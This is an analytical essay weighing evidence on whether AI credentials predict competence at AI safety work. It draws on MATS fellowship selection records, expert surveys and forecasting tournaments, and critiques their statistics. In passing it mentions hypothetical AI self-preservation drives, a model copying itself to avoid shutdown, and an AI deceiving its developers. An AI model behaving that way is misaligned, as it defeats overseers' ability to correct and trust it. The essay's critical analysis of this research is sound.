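AI safety organisations rarely publish how their staff performed, but detailed records exist for one training programme. MATS, a fellowship in Berkeley and London, pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers, called mentors, for about three months, and has supported more than 500 people since late 2021. Its records make it possible to compare what fellows put on their applications with how mentors later rated them and whether they published. Both outcomes concern people doing AI safety research, though neither shows that a fellow made any AI system safer.

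### How MATS chose its fellows in 2026

MATS does not ask for a degree. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, adults of all backgrounds and levels of experience can apply. MATS advises them to show their skills through publications, blog posts or open-source projects, and to get strong references from known researchers. Some of these are credentials, but people without credentials can also write blog posts.

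Until 2026, each "stream", meaning one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, mostly reviewed its own applicants. The summer 2026 cohort was the first to go through a central review. Applicants began by describing their background and motivation and choosing research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. For the empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems, the model then graded the remaining applicants and combined the grades into one score:

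score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up 50% of the technical grade, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. Research experience counted in full if it closely matched the streams' work, but at only 60% if it was distant. A physicist's research grade of 3 could therefore fall to 1.8, lowering the total by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. The formula has no term for a degree, though the model could count publications as evidence of expertise.

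In the last stage, mentors read the applications to their own streams, often set work tests or interviews, and ranked the people they wanted. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned website about MATS admissions, 1,991 of 2,203 applicants passed the first screen, 804 reached the mentors, 189 appeared on at least one mentor's list and 126 received offers.

*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the central score predicted which empirical applicants the mentors would rank, with an AUC of 0.82. But the score had also largely decided which applicants reached the mentors, so the AUC of 0.68 among those who did is a fairer figure. It still measures how far two sets of selectors agreed, not how well anyone did research.

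### An unsigned analysis of MATS's records

Most of the other figures come from the same website, *MATS fellow selection — cross-part analysis* (2026), which contains 31 short analyses. Its front page gives 10 May 2026 as the date it was generated but names no author or publisher. The data almost certainly came from MATS, since few others could have the applicants' coding scores, referees and mentor ratings. The analyst also wrote recommendations for the next admissions round. The method notes refer to a file called CLAUDE.md and to "project memory", which suggests an AI coding assistant did at least some of the work.

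MATS's own pages are consistent with the general picture. For example, *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. But MATS's public admissions pages don't mention the analysis, so it is unclear whether MATS endorses it. Most likely, someone working for MATS prepared it for colleagues.

The commentary on the site sometimes contradicts the tables beside it. The analyst claims that application features explain less than 25% of the variance in mentors' ratings, but the table gives 33.9% for one cohort and 26.4% for another. *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports that policy applicants whom mentors ranked scored visibly higher on a writing test, but the table gives both groups an average of 3.2 and a median of 3.5. The site also describes the summer programme as having just started, although MATS's own dates put the start in June. The tables are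 probably more reliable than the commentary, but outsiders can't check either against the data.

### Degrees among applicants and fellows

*How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives applicants' level of education for five cohorts. The seventh cohort was in winter 2024–25.

| Cohort | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% |
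| Seventh | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% |
| Eighth | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% |
| Ninth | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% |
| Tenth | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% |

The doctoral share of applicants rose from 20% to 28% over the first four cohorts, while the bachelor's share fell. The analyst, however, concluded that applicants were becoming less formally credentialed and that the doctoral share had shrunk modestly. The recorded doctoral share was 8% in the tenth cohort, but the shares for that cohort add up to only 75%, so about a quarter of its applicants have no recorded education level. The true doctoral share could be anywhere from 8% to 33%, so the sudden drop may be a fault in the records.

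The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives the education levels of the 63 scholars (now called fellows) MATS admitted. About 28% had a PhD or were studying for one, 30% had reached master's level, 38% had reached bachelor's level and 3% had no college education. 10% had finished a PhD. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 (46%) replied. The highest degree was a bachelor's for 40% of respondents, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%.

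Many people without doctorates get into MATS, but we would need admission rates by degree to tell whether a doctorate improves an applicant's chances. The alumni survey found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but MATS did not report whether the figure differed between people with and without doctorates.

### Predicting mentors' ratings

Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and "mission alignment", meaning commitment to MATS's goals. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* averages the four ratings and tests how well education level, a coding-test score and counts of familiar, applied and expert skills on each applicant's CV predict that average. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, it also uses reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on safety.

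A regression finds some pattern even in random numbers, because it chooses the weights that best fit the people in the sample. With k predictors of no value and n people, R² will average k/(n − 1). If the three counts of CV skills were separate predictors, the seventh cohort had five predictors and 57 fellows, so chance alone would give 5/56, or about 0.089. The reported value was 0.077. The usual correction is

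adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − k − 1)

| Cohort | Fellows | Assumed predictors | Reported R² | R² from chance alone | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 5 | 0.077 | 0.089 | −0.013 |
| Eighth | 67 | 9 | 0.339 | 0.136 | 0.235 |
| Ninth | 55 | 9 | 0.264 | 0.167 | 0.117 |

Useless predictors would match or beat the seventh cohort's figure about half the time, the eighth's less than one time in a hundred, and the ninth's about one time in ten. The application therefore probably contained some information about how mentors would rate the eighth cohort.

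These numbers depend on assumptions about the analyst's method. If the analyst entered the CV counts as a single total, the adjusted values would be 0.025, 0.261 and 0.154. The sample sizes are also uncertain, because *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, the site's own summary, gives 37 fellows for the seventh cohort and 58 for the eighth. Neither change would meaningfully improve the seventh cohort's result.

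The coefficient for education would be the most relevant number here, but it appears only in a chart and the analyst did not calculate a margin of error for it, so its size and sign are unknown. The analyst concluded that no feature, presumably including education, was consistently a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

*Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, also on the site, gives a rough idea of how much education could have added. It uses the reviewers' scores and CV counts without education or the coding test, and its R² is 0.201 in the eighth cohort and 0.212 in the ninth. With education and the coding test included, R² is higher by about 0.14 in the eighth cohort and 0.05 in the ninth, but two useless predictors would add about 0.03 in each. Education could therefore explain little in the ninth cohort, though it may have mattered in the eighth, either positively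 or negatively. The comparison is loose because the eighth-cohort regression covered 67 fellows with education and the coding test included and 86 without them.

The reviewers' four scores were better predictors than the CV counts. On their own, the scores had an R² of 0.161 in the eighth cohort and 0.183 in the ninth. After adjustment, the figure was about 0.12 in both cohorts, compared with about 0.01 for the CV counts. Reviewers who read the application and judged the applicant's research seem to have learned something that a tally of skills did not capture. However, the full rubric for 2026 is richer than this tally, and the analyst had not applied it to earlier cohorts.

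### Referees from AI and from AI safety

*Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* is the closest thing on the site to a test of AI credentials. It covers 86 fellows in the ninth cohort. The 40 fellows with a referee from academic AI or machine learning had an average rating of 7.18 out of 10, compared with 7.67 for the other 46. Fellows with a referee from the AI industry averaged 0.33 points lower than those without one, while fellows with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 0.33 points higher than those without one.

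This is weak support for the view that AI credentials don't carry over to safety. Ratings in that cohort varied by roughly a point between fellows, so the gap of 0.49 for academic AI referees is only about twice its standard error. The analyst compared seven kinds of referee, so one gap of that size could easily appear by chance. Two of the four ratings also depend on knowledge of AI safety and commitment to it, which gives someone from an AI safety organisation an advantage.

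Once the analyst accounted for the reviewers' scores, whether a fellow had a referee from an AI safety organisation did not improve the prediction. The reviewers may already have noticed whatever made those fellows stand out. The site has no equivalent calculation for academic AI referees.

### The halo effect and disagreement between outcomes

Mentors' four ratings of fellows mostly move together, which limits how well they can distinguish fellows who are good at research but know little about AI safety from those for whom the reverse is true. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of the ratings that captures the most variation. That combination accounted for 60% to 69% of the variance in each of four cohorts. If the four ratings were unrelated, it would account for only slightly more than 25%.

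If every pair of ratings has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + 3r)/4. A share of 60% therefore corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.47, and a share of 69% to about 0.59.

The analyst attributed this to the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences judgements about their particular qualities. A mentor impressed by a fellow's doctorate might give higher marks for everything, including commitment to safety. Mentors had usually seen the applications and chosen the fellows themselves, so they also had some reason to think well of their choices. But good researchers may learn the safety literature faster, which would produce the same correlations without any bias. To separate the two explanations, MATS could have one person grade a fellow's experiments and another, who has never met the fellow, grade a written test of AI safety knowledge.

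Mentors may also be optimistic. After the winter 2023–24 programme, they judged that 77% of the 56 scholars they evaluated could achieve a first-author paper at a top conference. The site's records include 51 people from that cohort, and by 2026, 33 (65%) had published anything that MATS tracked. Some of the others may have been able to write a paper but taken jobs where they didn't publish.

The outcomes MATS records also correlate only weakly with one another. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these grades correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts, and with whether the fellow later published at between −0.03 and 0.08. Planning research and carrying it out may be different skills, or one of the measures may be mostly noise. A feature that predicts success on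 one measure may not predict it on another, so an employer needs to know which measure a claim about MATS fellows' success is based on.

### Coding scores and selection

The best-known finding in the analysis is what the analyst calls the "CodeSignal paradox", after the company that supplied a coding test. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted admission in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. But among the fellows, its correlations with mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The average, weighted by number of fellows, is −0.09, with a margin of error of about ±0.14. The analyst recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

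These correlations don't justify the recommendation, though it may be right. Selectors saw the test scores in those cohorts, so range restriction probably weakened the correlations. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 40% of accepted scholars had a perfect score on a CodeSignal test, compared with 15% of applicants.

Mentors may also have let other strengths make up for a low coding score, as the invented fellowship did with degrees and portfolios. In the eighth cohort, fellows with higher coding scores tended to have lower ratings for AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, with a correlation of −0.33 for each. Learning to program is unlikely to make people care less about safety, so perhaps mentors took some excellent programmers who were new to the subject and some committed safety researchers who programmed less well.

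The same problem affects education, so even a coefficient of zero among fellows would not show that mentors could have ignored degrees when choosing them. MATS has no research ratings for the thousands of people it rejected, and could get some only by admitting a few such applicants as a trial.

A few exceptions in 2026 come closer to such a trial. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes 14 applicants whom MATS sent on to mentors because of their coding scores. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 applicants with the lowest overall scores among those who had advanced in the normal way. Another 14 had failed the central review but had trained with Neel Nanda, a mentor who works on interpretability and runs his own selection. Mentors, mostly Nanda himself, ranked eight of them. He may have seen ability that the application had missed, or he may have preferred people he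 had already taught. Both groups are tiny, and being ranked doesn't show that an applicant will do good research.

MATS also tried a test of "research taste", in which applicants assessed an imaginary research direction. According to *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors ranked 47% of applicants with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom grade. The test scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with the central score, so the test apparently measures something different. But 24 people whom graders flagged for cheating with AI tools scored 64 on average, as high as the honest top group. Work tests have a good record in ordinary hiring, but an unsupervised test may now partly measure whether applicants followed the rules.

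The central score did not predict results on a take-home test that Anthropic had designed for one group of mentors. Among 87 people, the correlation was 0.05, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. Nearly all of them had passed the central review, so the result is better evidence about ranking strong applicants than about screening out weak ones.

MATS still uses coding tests, and it told empirical applicants in the round that closed in September 2026 to expect one lasting three to five hours. It described the standardized assessments for its autumn programme as covering the "skills most predictive of success". That may turn out to be true, but when the analysis appeared, no mentor had yet rated a fellow chosen by the new process.

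### Predicting later publications

*Do application features predict post-program publications?* used similar features to predict whether a fellow would publish anything after MATS. The AUCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.78, described there as a moderate signal. These are in-sample figures, meaning each model was tested on the same people used to build it.

We can use the same method to estimate how well useless predictors would have performed. The last column below gives these estimates, assuming normally distributed predictors, five or nine of them as before.

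| Cohort | Fellows | Published | Reported AUC | Approximate AUC from useless predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Seventh | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Eighth | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Ninth | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The reported figures are no better than this rough benchmark. The benchmark may be somewhat too high, because the analyst filled in missing answers with averages, which makes it harder for a model to fit noise. Concluding from these AUCs that applications predict publication would still be unwise. MATS could test the models properly by fitting them on one cohort and using them to predict publication in the next.

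In the eighth and ninth MATS cohorts, the reviewers' score for an applicant's publication record contributed most to predicting which fellows would publish. This is plausible, since someone who has already published knows how to finish a paper and may have others under way. But only 10 fellows published in one cohort and 13 in the other, which is too few to rank nine predictors reliably. Even a reliable result would show only that past publications predict later ones, which are themselves a credential.

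The sample may also have left out many of the strongest fellows. The table for the eighth cohort covers 21 people, but the site lists another 75 under the label "8.1", apparently those who stayed for a six- to twelve-month extension. About 63% of the 75 had published, compared with 48% of the 21. Fellows need their mentor's endorsement to stay, so a model built on the 21 mainly describes people who did not apply for the extension or did not get it.

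Publication rates also can't show whether MATS has become better at choosing people. In *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, the rate falls from 62% in the sixth cohort to 14% in the ninth, mainly because recent fellows have had less time to write. Over the same cohorts, average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5, while the share of applicants with doctorates rose by eight percentage points. If having a doctorate raised ratings very much, we might expect some increase in the average, but mentors may rate fellows relative to others in the same cohort.

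### A fellowship as a credential

A place at MATS is now a credential too. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports a 2025 survey in which alumni explained how the programme had helped them. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. It says that connections and validation came up more often than skills, although skills came first in the table. The 123 respondents chose whether to take part, and successful alumni were probably keener to reply.

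The 2024 survey also asked alumni who had got past a first job interview how MATS had contributed. About 49% named research or technical skills, and 38% named "legible career capital", roughly, achievements that an employer can easily recognize. So the programme seems to work partly as training and partly as a signal, much as a PhD does. But at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, over 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment.

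MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Measuring how much of this is due to the fellowship would require following similar applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected. Employment is also a poor test of competence, because the mentors, referees and employers often belong to the same small field. MATS chooses its mentors partly by asking experts in that field about the prospective mentors' research. If those experts share a mistaken idea of good safety research, an applicant who fits it could get a place, a high rating and a job offer, and the later successes would seem to confirm the earlier ones.

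### The Yale fellowship and other programmes

Other AI safety training programmes, such as SPAR, ARENA and LASR Labs, do not appear to have published records that connect applicants' degrees with their later performance. The nearest comparison comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has funded much AI safety work. A student group at Yale runs an introductory fellowship in which members read and discuss the movement's ideas. Jessica McCurdy and Thomas Woodside examined its admissions in *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*.

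The group interviewed every applicant it was seriously considering. It scored several qualities separately because the organizers thought a single overall impression was too open to bias. McCurdy and Woodside added up each fellow's scores and compared the total with how involved the fellow later became in the group. The totals did not predict involvement, so making an interview more structured does not guarantee that it will be useful.

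A reader suggested that range restriction could explain the result, and McCurdy and Woodside agreed that it might for some cohorts. The group interviewed 37 people in autumn 2018 and 40 in summer 2020, and admitted about 15 each time. In the two spring rounds it interviewed only 22 people and admitted most of them, so scores should have varied more among those fellows. The reader replied that the applicants might all have been strong already, in which case there would have been little difference between them for the scores to measure, even before anyone was rejected.

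Involvement in a student group is also very different from competence at research. A fellow could take the ideas seriously and start a career in AI safety without attending another meeting, and McCurdy and Woodside acknowledged that their measure would miss such people. Their result is a reason for caution about choosing fellows by interview, but the interviewers were not scoring degrees and the fellows were not doing AI safety research.

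## Surveys and forecasts by credentialed AI researchers

MATS's records cover people who had already chosen AI safety. Most people with strong AI credentials work on something else, and much of the evidence about them comes from surveys in which they report how well they know the safety field's ideas or predict what AI will do. If AI credentials carry over to safety, people who hold them should know those ideas fairly well and predict fairly accurately, though neither is the same as making AI safe.

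### Familiarity with AI safety concepts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in AI on how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Most of the 1,090 people Field emailed had published at NeurIPS. About 10% replied, and only 87 of them reached the final third of the survey.

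Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their human supervisors. The table gives the share of respondents who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

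| Concept | Subject | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% | 80% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% | 63% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% | 44% |
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% | 30% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% | 0% |
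| Machine learning algorithms | Machine learning | 0% | 0% |

Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that an AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed.

In Field's survey, 21% of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, but the abstract misreports this as the share who had heard of it. At least 37% had heard of it, since that many knew at least a little about it. The share is probably higher, because the other 63% includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing more.

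People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity explains about 5% of the variance in that opinion. If 87 people answered both questions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.42 to −0.02. Field also reports that 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Only about 20 people knew it that well, so the 15% is about three people.

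AI safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, and most of them came from the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Field's occupation percentages fit a sample of 86 people better than one of 111, and 9.3% of 86 would be eight safety researchers. Their average answers to the risk questions are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered that part. Those seven averaged 1.29 on whether we can always turn AI off, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), so none of them can have agreed.

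If all seven knew scalable oversight well, then about three of the other 13 people who knew it (23%) agreed with the statement. Among everyone else, 41% agreed, but with a group of only 13 the difference could easily be chance. A few people from one fellowship may therefore account for much of the apparent link between knowing the safety literature and worrying about AI.

The safety researchers knew slightly less about machine learning, especially harder topics such as Markov random fields, a way of representing which variables in a model depend directly on one another. This is weak evidence because there were so few of them, but people probably do know the subject they have spent their time on better than the other.

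### Why vocabulary is a poor test of competence

Field concludes that expertise in developing AI does not necessarily transfer to AI safety, and quotes Yampolskiy's comparison with software developers and security experts in support. This conclusion is hard to dispute, but the survey is much weaker evidence that people who develop AI would be bad at safety work.

Researchers can understand an idea from AI safety without knowing its name, as the survey's machine-learning questions suggest. In that half of the survey, 43% of respondents had at most heard of the term "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Anyone who trains an ordinary classifier does roughly this, so not knowing the term doesn't show that someone can't do machine learning. Similarly, about 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will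 emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most respondents didn't know the term for the theory that predicts this.

Field asked people to rate their own knowledge but did not ask them to define any terms. Some may have claimed to know a term because it sounded familiar, and others may have understated their knowledge.

He suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the alignment literature than from disagreement with it. The correlation would look the same if scepticism caused the unfamiliarity. People who think the danger is remote have less reason to read about it than people who already worry, so they are less likely to learn the terms.

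The survey also included a small experiment in which Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts and compared their opinions before and after reading it. Three were warnings about technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely moved, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, a clear explanation should have had some effect. But respondents read for less than five minutes, and each text had only about 22 readers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

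Even if a longer course did make people worry more, that wouldn't show that the theory was right. People who know what an astrologer means by a "trine" are probably more likely than others to believe in astrology, mainly because believers are the ones who learn the word. Instrumental convergence has much better arguments behind it than astrology does, but the case for it has to rest on those arguments. Some people who clearly know the arguments also reject their conclusions. LeCun has publicly debated the danger with Bengio, and Field lists him among those who think the chance of catastrophe is effectively zero.

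A direct test of competence would be to give people a flawed safety evaluation and ask them to find the flaw. Graders who didn't know the participants' backgrounds could then compare AI researchers, safety researchers, and engineers from other fields. Familiarity with the literature matters more when a government wants an opinion on the arguments themselves. An official who asks a machine-learning professor whether AI could escape human control should find out whether the professor has read the arguments that it could.

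### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, so everyone in its samples has a credential. Katja Grace writes in the group's methods *FAQ* that she led surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group published its newest results in September 2026. The 2023 survey is especially useful for judging how stable the forecasts are, because Grace's team had asked mostly the same questions fourteen months earlier.

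*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047 if science continued undisrupted, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. The newer sample drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, which may account for some of the change. Grace and colleagues also checked for bias in who took part and found that most groups responded at similar rates.

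ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and forecasts should change after important news. But if one year's news can move the forecast date by 13 years, the researchers in the earlier survey had missed something important about how fast AI was improving.

The answers also depended heavily on wording. When Grace's team asked when every occupation would become fully automatable, respondents gave an even chance of it happening by 2116, 69 years after their date for machines outperforming humans at every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same. AI Impacts points out that the two questions always get very different answers and that individual researchers disagree widely on both. Researchers who publish at top conferences have shown that they can do AI research, but they apparently don't have a settled view of when AI will match them.

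These surveys included only people who had published, so the results can't show whether credentialed researchers forecast better than other people. Testing that would require a comparison group and questions with known answers.

### Experts and superforecasters on catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, compared people chosen for their credentials with people chosen for their forecasting record. Some of the 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes superforecasters as people who made highly accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics, and reports that follow-up research found they stayed accurate for several years. Two analysts selected the experts by reviewing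 applicants' publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

For all causes combined, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, according to the institute's launch post, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Participants had four months to discuss their reasons and could earn money by persuading others, but neither group changed the other's views much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

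The experts may have worried more about AI than the superforecasters partly because of how they were recruited, rather than because they knew more about it. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has taken the danger from AI seriously for years. Busy experts who thought the subject far-fetched also had little reason to stay, and a reader of the launch post noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

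People who rated the risk from AI as high also tended to rate the risks from biological threats and nuclear war as high. Knowledge of machine learning can't explain that pattern, so some of the disagreement probably comes from how dangerous people think the world is in general.

The answer format can also affect people's estimates of very small chances. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but the tournament had not tested this.

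### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In 2023 the institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism had recommended the worried group, all of whom were domain experts. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts.

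Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely AI was to cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. They defined this as human extinction or a collapse so severe that civilization would not recover for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among worried participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Rosenberg and colleagues had picked people who disagreed strongly, so these figures describe two opposing groups and don't show what typical experts believe.

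This project was a much better test of Field's suggestion about unfamiliarity than a five-minute reading. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Ignorance of the case for AI risk can't be the main reason these sceptics rejected it, though it may still explain why many AI researchers who have spent little time on the subject do.

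The groups largely agreed that AI would become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing every human would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. Experience in machine learning may help people judge the first two questions, but it is much less help in judging the difficulty of killing everyone or the behaviour of governments.

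The next few years would not settle the argument either. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organization would find that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow a typical gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

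The two groups' long-run forecasts were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group thought more about what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. People don't acquire either attitude by getting a PhD in machine learning, although some kinds of training may encourage one or the other.

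### Forecasts with known answers

The tournament also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Four of these were about AI. Three were about language models' scores on the tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

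| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts gave each of the four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes weren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected in general, which helps explain all four. Multiplying the four ratios as if the outcomes were independent would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but treating the outcomes as a single surprise lowers that to about 3 to 1. This is some evidence that knowledge of AI helped, but luck could easily produce a result like that.

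The forecasts about climate technology are another reason for caution. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Perhaps people who choose to work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and optimism about AI in 2022 happened to be correct.

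Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Selecting people by their publications or by their forecasting record therefore seems to have found better forecasters than the public, though the public sample answered a survey, while the experts and superforecasters spent months in a tournament.

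Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the recent trend. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. Using the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

### The 2025–2026 expert panel

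Since June 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The experts include computer scientists, economists, people from AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of these four groups of experts.

The panel's early record on AI progress looks much like the tournament's. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of the problems on a very hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader pointed out that earlier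 models had already solved three between them, which makes the jump look less dramatic. The forecast was still far off, because a model reached the level predicted for the end of 2030 several years early.

In spring 2026 the institute asked about METR's "time horizon", the length of the longest software tasks a model can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model's horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that the longest such horizon by the end of the year would be 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast, and the other two will probably prove too low as well.

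The difference between experts and superforecasters has also changed. In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. In the panel's late 2025 survey the groups mostly agreed, and where they didn't, experts usually expected more progress. By spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected an AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's forecast. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a similar result for AGI, with a median year of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. People with a good forecasting record seem to have revised their views more quickly, though the experts may prove more accurate.

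Those AGI dates are predictions of when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, assuming they agreed before 2100. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The first report used the same approach but presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. After readers objected, the institute corrected it to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030.

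Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Open Philanthropy examined a tournament on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, and found no overall tendency to expect too much or too little progress. However, the forecasts were only slightly more accurate than chance.

### Forecasting progress and making AI safe

Forecasting AI progress accurately does not show that someone can make AI safe. Knowing in 2022 that an AI would soon win a mathematics medal would not have told anyone how to stop that AI from deceiving its developers. The trend-extending rule matched or beat individual experts' forecasts, even though it contained no knowledge of AI or how to control it.

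Accuracy about progress didn't show whose view of the risk to trust. In the tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Participants who best predicted others' answers gave lower estimates of risk, but this may show only that they understood the other participants. A commenter listed several forecasters with excellent records who rated the danger from AI higher than the average superforecaster did, but acknowledged that such a small sample proved little.

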